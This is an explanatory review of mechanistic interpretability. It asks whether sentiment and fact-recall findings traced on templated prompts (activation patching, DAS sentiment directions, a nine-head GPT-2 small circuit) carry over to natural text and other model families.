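# Templated prompts in sentiment and fact-recall tracings: do the findings hold on natural text and other models?

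## Why tracings use templates, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers read and alter the numbers the network computes along the way. Much of their work on language models consists of tracings, in which they pick a behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and look for the internal parts and steps that produce it. Researchers have extensively traced how models handle sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative in tone) and recall facts.

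Most of these tracings start from a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots that the researcher fills from word lists to produce many nearly identical prompts. Natural text, which people write for their own purposes rather than for an experiment, varies more in length, order and subject matter, and a model may process it through different mechanisms. Findings from templates may therefore have limited external validity, the degree to which a finding holds beyond the prompts and models studied.

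*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychology, divides external validity into generalisation across prompts, tasks, model families and model versions. Interpretability researchers have only partly addressed these. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) could cite little earlier work that tested a traced mechanism on prompts outside the format used to find it, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the transfer of conclusions between model families as an open question.

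### Transformers and interventions

All the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Head 10.4 is head 4 of layer 10. The model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more likely.

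A direction is a unit vector d in the residual stream along which some concept is supposed to vary. If x is the residual stream at a token, the dot product x·d is a single number. For a good sentiment direction, that number is high at "great" and low at "terrible".

To find out whether an internal value matters for the output, researchers change it and watch what happens. The standard method is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

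1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the internal values.
2. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, with one component's value overwritten by the saved value from the clean run.

If the third run outputs "Paris" again, the overwritten component carried information that the answer depends on. Causal tracing, a variant common in work on fact recall, creates the corrupted run by adding noise to the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt.

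The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Take some invented numbers. On the clean prompt the model gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" a logit of 11, a difference of +4. On the corrupted prompt the scores are 10 and 14, so the difference is −4. With one MLP layer patched, the corrupted prompt yields 13 for "Paris" and 11 for "Rome", a difference of +2. Zhang and Nanda put such results on a common scale:

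share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here that is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. One weakness of the logit difference is that it can improve when a patch merely damages the model, because the damage tends to lower the logit of the wrong answer, which the corrupted prompt had raised.

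The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a late component needs input from both of two earlier ones, restoring only one of them won't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one will stop it.

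Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher replaces a component's value with zero or with its average over a dataset. Directional ablation changes the vector x only along one direction d, usually by setting x·d to its average m, so that x becomes x − (x·d)d + md.

Researchers use patching and ablation to single out a set of components, which they call a circuit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation that is responsible for a significant proportion of its behaviour on a defined task. A circuit under this definition need not be the smallest such part or the only one.

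### Why the prompts come from templates

Tracings use templates mainly because of patching. A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so the researcher needs to know exactly what that difference is. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between it and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Using an Italian version as the second prompt would find the parts that register the language, and using a pair that ends in "the city of" and "the country of" would find the parts that select which attribute to recall. Two reviews taken from a website would differ in dozens of ways, so a successful patch between them would be very hard to interpret.

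The prompts in a pair also have to line up, because the researcher copies a value from one position in one run to the same position in the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore builds each corrupted prompt by making the smallest change that removes the cue, keeping the number of tokens constant. Averaging over many prompts has a stricter requirement. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that scores can be added up position by position only if every prompt has the same length and each position plays the same role throughout. For some well-known datasets, a looser alignment is enough. In indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", researchers marked by hand five token roles that all the templates share,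 but natural text has no such ready-made roles.

Answers also need to be single tokens, because a logit is a score for one token. This takes some care even in simple tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), a study of how models continue number sequences, put a space before each number word because the model would otherwise split some words above ten into several tokens. With numerals in the 500s, the model sometimes predicted "5" as the next token and sometimes "524".

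The last reason is that small models, which are easier to analyze, fail at harder prompts. Tigges and colleagues called their movie-review template the "simplest toy task we could imagine" for getting the smallest models they tested to respond to sentiment. A second template, about two characters who feel differently about parties, was too hard for most of their models. According to the 2023 preprint of the same work, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, the smallest model that could do it was Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

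### What a template holds fixed

The features that make a template convenient also limit what a tracing can establish. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results are evidence only about the model's behaviour on the prompts used.

The plainest problem with templates is that they fix word positions. If the adjective is always the sixth word, a head that attends to adjectives and a head that attends to the sixth word look the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which traces how a model matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects, checked for this by altering its original template in six ways. The circuit still worked under most of them but failed when an adverb came just before the verb to be predicted, which the original template alone would not have shown.

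Topic is harder to separate from sentiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. A template about films contains no such cases, so the direction it yields could represent sentiment in general or only verdicts on films, and more prompts from the same template will not show which.

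In prompts about facts, the constant element is often the relation, meaning the attribute of the subject that the model must recall. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any component that handles the concept of a political leader or the fact that the answer is a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

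The order of subject and relation also matters, because attention heads copy only from earlier positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has to process the whole name before it has any information about what the prompt asks. In "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", the relation comes first, so the model can already use it while processing the name. If early and late positions play different roles in the first kind of prompt, the word order might therefore be the reason, and finding out requires a test with the order reversed.

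### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers commonly drop the prompts that a model gets wrong, reasoning that a failed behaviour has no mechanism to trace. The share removed depends on the material. Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment direction on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence movie reviews with human sentiment labels, and dropped the 17% that Pythia-1.4b misclassified. Zhang and Nanda kept the errors in a set of 145 pairs of fact prompts. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, was right 49% of the time on that set, so filtering would have discarded about half the data. A finding from filtered data applies only to text that the model already handles.

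The filter also sets accuracy to 100% before the experiment begins. To say how much an intervention destroys, one has to allow for the answers that a model would get right by chance:

share of above-chance accuracy lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Tigges and colleagues filtered a set of Treebank reviews to those that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since chance is 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. The 2023 preprint reports this result in its abstract as the 76% loss, and the 2024 version reports it as the 62% accuracy.

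When baseline accuracy is 100%, an intervention can only lower it. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 two-way questions and has at most a weak preference on the other 40, of which it gets 20 right. The filter keeps 80 questions. Now suppose an intervention unrelated to the task disturbs the weak preferences enough to flip half of those 20 lucky answers. Accuracy drops to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and the formula gives a 25% loss of above-chance accuracy even though all the reliable answers are intact.

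A filtered experiment therefore needs a control intervention. Tigges and colleagues repeated the ablation with a few random directions and saw accuracy and logit difference change by less than 1%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the drop they saw when they ablated the sentiment direction. This control is lenient, though, because a random direction in a vector of thousands of numbers captures very little of the variation, and removing it hardly disturbs the model. A stricter control would ablate an unrelated direction along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the sentiment direction.

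### What changed, and which claim survived

"The finding generalises" can mean many things, depending partly on what the later test changed. The test may have reworded the prompt, moved to another topic or relation, used natural text, or used a model of another size or family. These changes are not equally informative. Natural text changes wording, length, order and topic together, so a success there shows that the finding can survive several changes at once, while a failure doesn't show which change caused it. Tests on natural text also tend to keep some template wording. Tigges and colleagues, for example, wrapped each phrase in "Review Text:" and "Review Sentiment:" to get a one-word verdict.

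A tracing usually includes several claims, so we also need to ask which of them carried over. One may be that a representation exists, for instance that some direction separates positive from negative text. Others may concern where in the model that representation sits, which components produce or read it, and what procedure those components carry out. Papers do not always distinguish these claims. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), so the count reflects loose wording, not the share of claims that are wrong.

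The claim that a representation exists requires the least evidence. But finding a direction in a second dataset doesn't show that it is the same direction as in the first. Joshi and colleagues warn that a concept may occupy several dimensions, in which case each dataset will bring out the one that varies most in it. Applying the original direction, unchanged, to the new text is a more demanding test than finding a direction there.

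Location can mean an absolute layer number or a relative depth, such as halfway through the model. Relative depth is usually more sensible for comparing models with different numbers of layers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how consistent a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the immediately preceding token, is across models. He studied four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each that differed only in their random starting point. Such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. Their location varied considerably more than their timing, especially between sizes. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not intervene on them, so their function is only inferred.

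Named components cannot literally carry over from one model to another. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott explains in the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, and if the same model is trained again from another random start, there is no reason to expect the head with the same number to do the same job. Researchers comparing models can only test whether some heads fit the same functional description. Within one model, they can test whether the same components produce the behavior on other prompts, and the results so far conflict.

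Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which posed the same task in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many of their connections within a group but almost none between groups. Templates also mattered in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also on agreement, reports nearly the opposite. One circuit, found with one template, controlled agreement in other templates and in naturalistic sentences, and it worked with 13 new pairs of subjects and 36 new pairs of verbs. But the first study compared circuits from separate searches, while the second tested a finished circuit on new prompts.

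Comparing the connections that two searches return is a poor way to tell whether the model uses the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed visibly in structure. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under identical conditions also disagreed, so part of the difference was noise from the search. The study varied word frequency but not the sentence pattern, so its result does not explain away the two groups of templates in GPT-2 small. Settling that case would require running each group's circuit on the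 other group's prompts.

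## The sentiment direction learned from toy movie reviews

Tigges and colleagues learned a sentiment direction from a single sentence pattern, then applied it unchanged to human-written reviews. The pattern, ToyMovieReview, reads "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated", so the template contains no mixed verdicts, which are common in real reviews. The words come from a pool of 8 verbs and 85 adjectives, with 55 adjectives used for fitting and 30 for testing. After a positive or negative review, a model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible" respectively, so the researchers compared the average logit of a set of positive continuations with that of a set of negative ones.

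### Fitting the direction

At each layer, the researchers took the residual stream vector at the adjective in every prompt and looked for a direction that separates the positive prompts from the negative ones. One of their methods, k-means clustering, sorts the vectors into two groups by closeness, without using the labels, and takes the direction from one group's centre to the other's. Another, logistic regression, trains a classifier on the labelled vectors and uses the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction.

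Distributed alignment search (DAS) works from the model's answers instead. It relies on directional patching, which swaps only the value along one direction d between two prompts and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If x is the vector in the run being changed and x′ is the vector at the same position in the other prompt, then

x becomes x − (x·d)d + (x′·d)d

DAS pairs positive prompts with negative ones, measures how far this patch shifts the logit difference towards the other prompt's answer, and adjusts d by gradient descent to maximise this shift. This gives DAS a built-in advantage in patching tests, because it optimises the quantity they measure. The other two methods never use the model's output.

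In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the three methods gave similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space with thousands of dimensions. The similarity was 0.95 between k-means and logistic regression, 0.82 between k-means and DAS, and 0.86 between logistic regression and DAS. A random direction scored below 0.02 against all three. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods find noisy versions of the same direction.

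### From the template to the Treebank

The main test of transfer uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which human raters labelled both whole sentences and the phrases inside them. Tigges and colleagues reduced the labels to positive and negative and kept the unique phrases from the test portion that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly. They then paired phrases with the same number of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. Matching the lengths makes it more likely that the emotional words fall at similar positions, but paired phrases can otherwise be unrelated, so copying whole vectors between them would carry over subject matter and grammar along with the sentiment. Directional patching avoids this by swapping only one number per vector.

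The researchers compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" after the "Review Sentiment:" prompt. The template had required the model to produce different words, so a direction that only worked by promoting "great" and "terrible" would probably do badly here.

The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b. "Flipped" is the percentage of examples in which the patch reversed the model's answer. "Shift" is the average change in the logit difference, on a scale where 100% means the difference changed sign but kept its size. The rows for mean difference (the average positive vector minus the average negative one) and principal component analysis (PCA, the axis along which the vectors vary most) come from the 2023 preprint by Tigges and colleagues. The "kept" columns show the SST result divided by the template result.

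| Method | Flipped, template | Flipped, SST | Kept | Shift, template | Shift, SST | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 100.0% | 53.5% | 54% | 109.8% | 47.0% | 43% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% | 51% | 110.4% | 42.8% | 39% |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% | 41% | 110.2% | 35.9% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 19% | 71.1% | 30.8% | 43% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 21% | 73.9% | 27.5% | 37% |
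| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 20% | 67.2% | 22.1% | 33% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17% | 62.7% | 17.8% | 28% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% | – | 0.4% | 0.1% | – |

DAS keeps more than half of its effect on natural phrases when the effect is measured by flipped answers, while the other methods keep about a fifth. Logistic regression keeps as large a share as DAS when the effect is measured by the shift in logit difference. The results differ because an answer flips only when the shift passes 50%. If a positive phrase gives a logit difference of +4, a shift of 50% brings it to 0, and anything less leaves the answer unchanged. The average shift for DAS on SST is 47%, close enough to the threshold for about half the answers to flip. Logistic regression averages 31% and flips about one in six. DAS has the larger effect on SST by either measure, but its direction appears to transfer far better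 than the others mostly because of where the threshold falls.

Every figure in the table is the best result across layers, which somewhat overstates how well all the methods perform, and the template and SST results may come from different layers. In separate patching tests on SST, with the prompt "Overall the movie was very" and the answers "good" and "bad", the effect was usually largest near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is more than a property of individual words, because they would have expected a word-level property to do best at the first or last layer. They suggest that middle layers form more abstract concepts, but call this explanation speculative.

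The patch changes only one layer and leaves the identity of the words intact, so later layers may recompute the original sentiment. The 53.5% therefore can't be read as the share of sentiment processing that runs through this direction.

### More dimensions, less transfer

DAS can also learn a subspace of two or more dimensions and patch them all at once. On the template this changes little, as the shift stays at about 110% and the share of flipped answers stays above 95%. All the template percentages are multiples of 1/22, so the test set may have held as few as 22 prompts, and the fall from 100% to 95.5% may come from a single prompt. On SST the share of flipped answers drops from 53.5% to 49.0% with two dimensions and to 39.4% with three.

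The most likely explanation is that the extra dimensions fit the template. One dimension already flips every answer on the template, so a second can add little about sentiment, and DAS can use it to fit whatever else raises the score, such as the fixed word order or the particular continuations. Swapping the values along these extra dimensions between two unrelated phrases from SST would then not help and might make the results worse. Similarly, in a related test in GPT-2 small, adding dimensions improved the fit to the movie template but not the result on a second template about a character's mood.

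Tigges and colleagues see that second test as support for the view that the sentiment shared across tasks is one-dimensional, which is a bit stronger than the data support. Sentiment in natural text could have a second dimension, such as one that separates mild approval from enthusiasm or anger from sadness, and no method could learn it from these prompts because the template never varies it. The researchers suspect that the direction could split into more specific ones. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction, and subtracting gives a "negative" one, so they don't consider the choice between one two-ended axis and two separate directions to be well defined.

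### Whole reviews

SST phrases are at most a sentence long. To test longer texts, Tigges and colleagues used reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), most of which are several sentences long. They took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the above-chance accuracy. The loss was 76% in the same kind of test on SST.

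Patching had shown that changing the value along the direction can be enough to change the answer. This ablation shows that the model needs the direction for most of its correct answers, at least with this prompt. However, the researchers describe a control with random directions for SST but not for IMDB. Accuracy on a balanced set can also fall to 50% because the ablation pushes every answer the same way, even if the model still separates good reviews from bad ones. On SST, the logit difference also fell by 71%. A uniform push would largely cancel out of that average if the classes were about equal in size, so the separation itself seems to have shrunk, at least on SST.

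Both datasets consist of movie reviews. Between them they change the wording, grammar and length of the text, and SST also changes the answer words. But the topic is the same as in the template, so neither test can show whether the direction covers more than opinions of movies.

### Web text, negation and other sentence patterns

Tigges and colleagues also tested the direction on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They calculated x·d for its tokens in the first layer of GPT-2 small, divided the range into 20 equal intervals, and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of context. Tokens at one end of the range were mostly positive, those at the other end were mostly negative, and those in a wide middle were neutral. The extremes included words that have little to do with reviews, such as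 those in phrases about migraines and cancer in remission.

This check is correlational. It didn't test how changing the direction affects the model's behavior, so it shows only that the direction sorts words by tone. The accuracy figures cover only the top and bottom 0.1% of values, or one token in 500. The check also uses first-layer vectors, to which the model has had little chance to add context, so it mostly tests what words mean by themselves.

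The published paper gives the same five accuracy figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, from 80.8% for DAS to 90.5% for logistic regression. Two models are very unlikely to agree to the decimal on all five methods, so one set is probably a copying error. In the preprint, Tigges and colleagues reported 78% for GPT-2 small with k-means, 89% with logistic regression and 86% with DAS, and they noted that humans had checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily. The figures seem reliable enough to put accuracy at roughly 80% to 90%, but not to rank the methods.

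A test on negation shows more directly how a model handles words in context. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" is negative by itself, but the sentence is encouraging. The researchers wrote 27 such examples and tracked x·d at the negated word through GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the value changed sign in 96% of the examples with the DAS and k-means directions and in all of them with logistic regression. The median change was 107% of the initial value for DAS, 86% for logistic regression and 69% for k-means. The direction seems to reflect what a word contributes to its sentence as well as its dictionary meaning. But this evidence is also correlational, and the researchers wrote the short examples themselves.

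They also checked whether the k-means clusters from the movie adjectives correctly sorted adverbs in a template that isn't about films: "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 100% in most layers on unseen movie adjectives and 100% from layer 1 to layer 11 on the movie verbs. On the adverbs, it was 50% in the first layer, peaked at 84% in layer 6, and fell to 66% in layer 8. GPT-2 medium reached 95% on the adverbs in layer 11 but 66% in layer 12. The clusters carry over to a new topic and word class in some layers and hardly at all in others, so the best layer's accuracy is a poor guide to the typical layer's.

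The researchers also intervened on open-ended text, while GPT-2 small was continuing a very positive comment on a film. They added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction to the model's first layer, and the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. This is causal evidence that the direction affects more than a one-word verdict, though it comes from only one prompt, and that prompt is about a film.

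### Gemma, Qwen and StableLM

Tigges and colleagues list five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Stability AI's StableLM. They don't list Meta's Llama. Different experiments covered different families, so "replicated" means something different for each. For Gemma-2B, they report direction comparisons, OpenWebText accuracies and patching on SST. For Qwen-1.8B, they report the comparisons and the patching but no OpenWebText accuracies, and for StableLM-3B they report no patching. They show the patching results for Gemma and Qwen only as curves, which again tend to peak near the middle layers. A numerical comparison across Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, another family, concerns sentiment stored at commas and doesn't involve the direction.

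In every model they fitted a new direction on the template, since a direction in one model's residual stream has no meaning in another's. What they repeated was the procedure. The cosine similarities between its results, all from the first layer, were mostly lower than in Pythia:

| Model | DAS and k-means | DAS and logistic regression | k-means and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
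| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Squaring a cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For the DAS and k-means directions, this share is 68% in Pythia-2.8b, 30% in Gemma and 9% in StableLM. All three are well above what random directions would give, but "noisy versions of one direction" describes Pythia much better than it describes StableLM.

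Directions that differ this much can still work about equally well. On OpenWebText in Gemma, k-means reached 92.8% accuracy and DAS 92.9%. In StableLM, k-means reached 77.7%, DAS 83.6% and logistic regression 90.7%. Each method was scored on its own most extreme tokens, so the accuracies don't refer to the same words. Still, the similar accuracies in Gemma are what one would expect if sentiment occupied several dimensions and each method found a different mixture of them, so Joshi and colleagues' warning about concepts with more than one dimension may well apply here. Some direction separated positive from negative words in each model family the researchers checked, but the claim that there is only one such direction looks weaker outside Pythia and GPT-2.

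### Whether DAS finds directions that the model uses

DAS looks for a direction that changes the answer when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction may play no part in the model's normal computation. This can happen when the direction combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but has the same value in both prompts, so it normally doesn't make their answers differ. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which changes the answer.

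They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. If we run the network on the input 1 and patch from the input 5 along the direction halfway between the first and second units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

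Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with "John" and "Mary". They used DAS to learn a direction inside an MLP in layer 8 that appeared to encode which name came first. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. The effect fell to 13.5% when they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. When they patched the MLP's entire hidden activation, the preference for the correct name rose by 8%. They tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain these results. An illusory direction can therefore transfer to new templates, so transfer isn't sufficient evidence that the model uses a direction.

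By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, where 100% eliminates it and anything more reverses it. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, and 123.6% when patching the whole vector. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every earlier component that affects later computation at a token position has to write to the residual stream there, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

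Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation may include such a part. In their example from the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8, while patching along the full direction gives 5, so the test would wrongly reject the correct direction.

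This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1. Scaled up to that length, (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this example it narrows the gap. Rescaling doesn't make the test reliable either, at least in this network. The network has only one output, so after rescaling, any direction with some connection to that output passes, including the illusory one, and the toy example can't settle the matter for either side.

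The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so removing nearly half of the preference through a single component is a lot. In a second experiment, on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that DAS is a trained model and needs many training examples and a separate test set. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where a DAS direction flipped 75% of answers in one paper and about 70% in the other.

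The sentiment direction holds up fairly well in this dispute. It lies in the residual stream, and the SST test meets the demand for separate data. Logistic regression and k-means, which can't exploit a dormant part because they never see the model's answers, also flip 15% to 17% of answers on SST, against 0.6% for a random direction. Some of the effect is therefore very unlikely to be a product of DAS's training. DAS's higher figure of 53.5% is harder to interpret. DAS may have found a more accurate direction, or it may partly be pushing the model into states that it doesn't normally enter. On the template, its shift of 109.8% is slightly more than the roughly 100% expected from swapping the two prompts. This doesn't rule out the direction, since the well-supported direction for name order also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector. The published table has no row for whole-vector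 patching, which would have helped. Tigges and colleagues list overfitting and unnatural activations as risks of DAS, and say this is one reason they included simpler methods. Nanda is an author of both papers.

### Fiction, hymns, letters and Facebook posts

Later work on literary text has tested sentiment directions on a much wider range of topics. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues use a method from their 2025 paper, *Continuous Sentiment Scores for Literary and Multilingual Contexts*. They average the vectors of clearly positive sentences, subtract the average for clearly negative ones, and score any new sentence by its dot product with the result. This is the mean-difference method again, but they learn the direction from natural sentences rather than from a template. Their 278-million-parameter model also differs, because it turns a whole sentence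 into one vector instead of predicting the next word. The study compares the scores with human ratings and doesn't intervene on the model, so its evidence is correlational.

The sentences come from three collections. Fiction4 contains Hemingway's prose, Sylvia Plath's poetry, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns from 1798 to 1873. EmoBank covers letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides, and the third collection consists of Facebook posts. Lyngbaek and colleagues measured the rank correlation between scores and human ratings for every combination:

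| Direction learned from | Tested on Fiction4 | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EmoBank | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

For any one set of test sentences, using a direction from another collection lowers the score by at most 0.04. When a direction is tested on the collection it came from, the score could be too high because the same sentences are used twice, but cross-validation gave nearly the same values. Even the direction from Facebook posts reached 0.62 on the hymns, compared with 0.67 for the direction from Fiction4. For comparison, a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on Twitter posts scored 0.74 on Facebook but only 0.60 on Fiction4.

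The lowest results tend to come from particular genres. Travel guides score 0.56 to 0.59 with all three directions. Poor transfer between collections can't be the reason, because the direction from Facebook does slightly better on travel guides than the one from EmoBank, the collection they belong to. Human raters also agreed less about travel guides than about any other genre in the study, which limits how well any score can match their ratings.

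These losses are much smaller than those in Pythia-1.4b, where the mean-difference direction's shift on SST was 37% of its shift on the template. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, training sentences and measures all differ. Reading sentiment off a vector is also easier than changing an answer through it, and good correlations across genres don't imply that an intervention would transfer equally well.

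Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that the centre of the neutral sentences in Fiction4 lies to one side of the line between the negative and positive ones, so the three groups form a triangle. If sentiment were a straight line, the neutral sentences would sit between the other two groups. The sentences as a whole form the curved cloud of the paper's title. The direction still ranks sentences well, but neutral text also differs from emotional text in some way that a single axis doesn't capture. ToyMovieReview has no neutral prompts, so a direction fitted to it could not have shown this.

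## The sentiment circuit and its summaries at commas and nouns

A sentiment direction shows how a model represents sentiment, but not which components write or use it. Tigges and colleagues looked for these components in GPT-2 small, using the movie template from which they had learned the direction. Some attention heads at the last token, "is", attend to the adjective and the verb and copy their sentiment to "is". Others read the sentiment from the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, because earlier heads have copied it there. A token used this way is called a summary position.

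### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

The researchers found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only for chosen later components and holds the rest of the network fixed. This measures what the head contributes along one route, whereas ordinary patching changes its output for every later component.

They worked backwards from the answer. First they patched the route from each head to the final output and kept the heads whose patch damaged the logit difference by at least 5%. Four heads passed: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. The researchers checked where these heads attend, then made 8.5 and 9.2 the receivers and searched for heads that supply them, which turned up 7.1 and 7.5. Lower thresholds added three weaker heads, 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9. The nine heads divide the work as follows:

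1. At the second "movie", heads 7.1 and 7.5, and more weakly 6.4, attend to the adjective and the verb and write their sentiment to this position.
2. At "is", head 8.5, and more weakly 9.10, read the sentiment stored at "movie".
3. Also at "is", heads 10.1 and 10.4, and more weakly 11.9, read the adjective and the verb directly.
4. Head 9.2 does both, attending to "movie" and to the adjective.

At "movie", patching head 7.1 along its route through heads 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching head 7.5 shifted it by 4%. The same patches had no such effect at other token positions. So GPT-2 small uses the summary at "movie", but the measured contribution on this template is modest.

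To check how much of the circuit's work depends on the sentiment direction, the researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb, first along that direction only and then along all directions:

| Patch | Answers flipped | Shift in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

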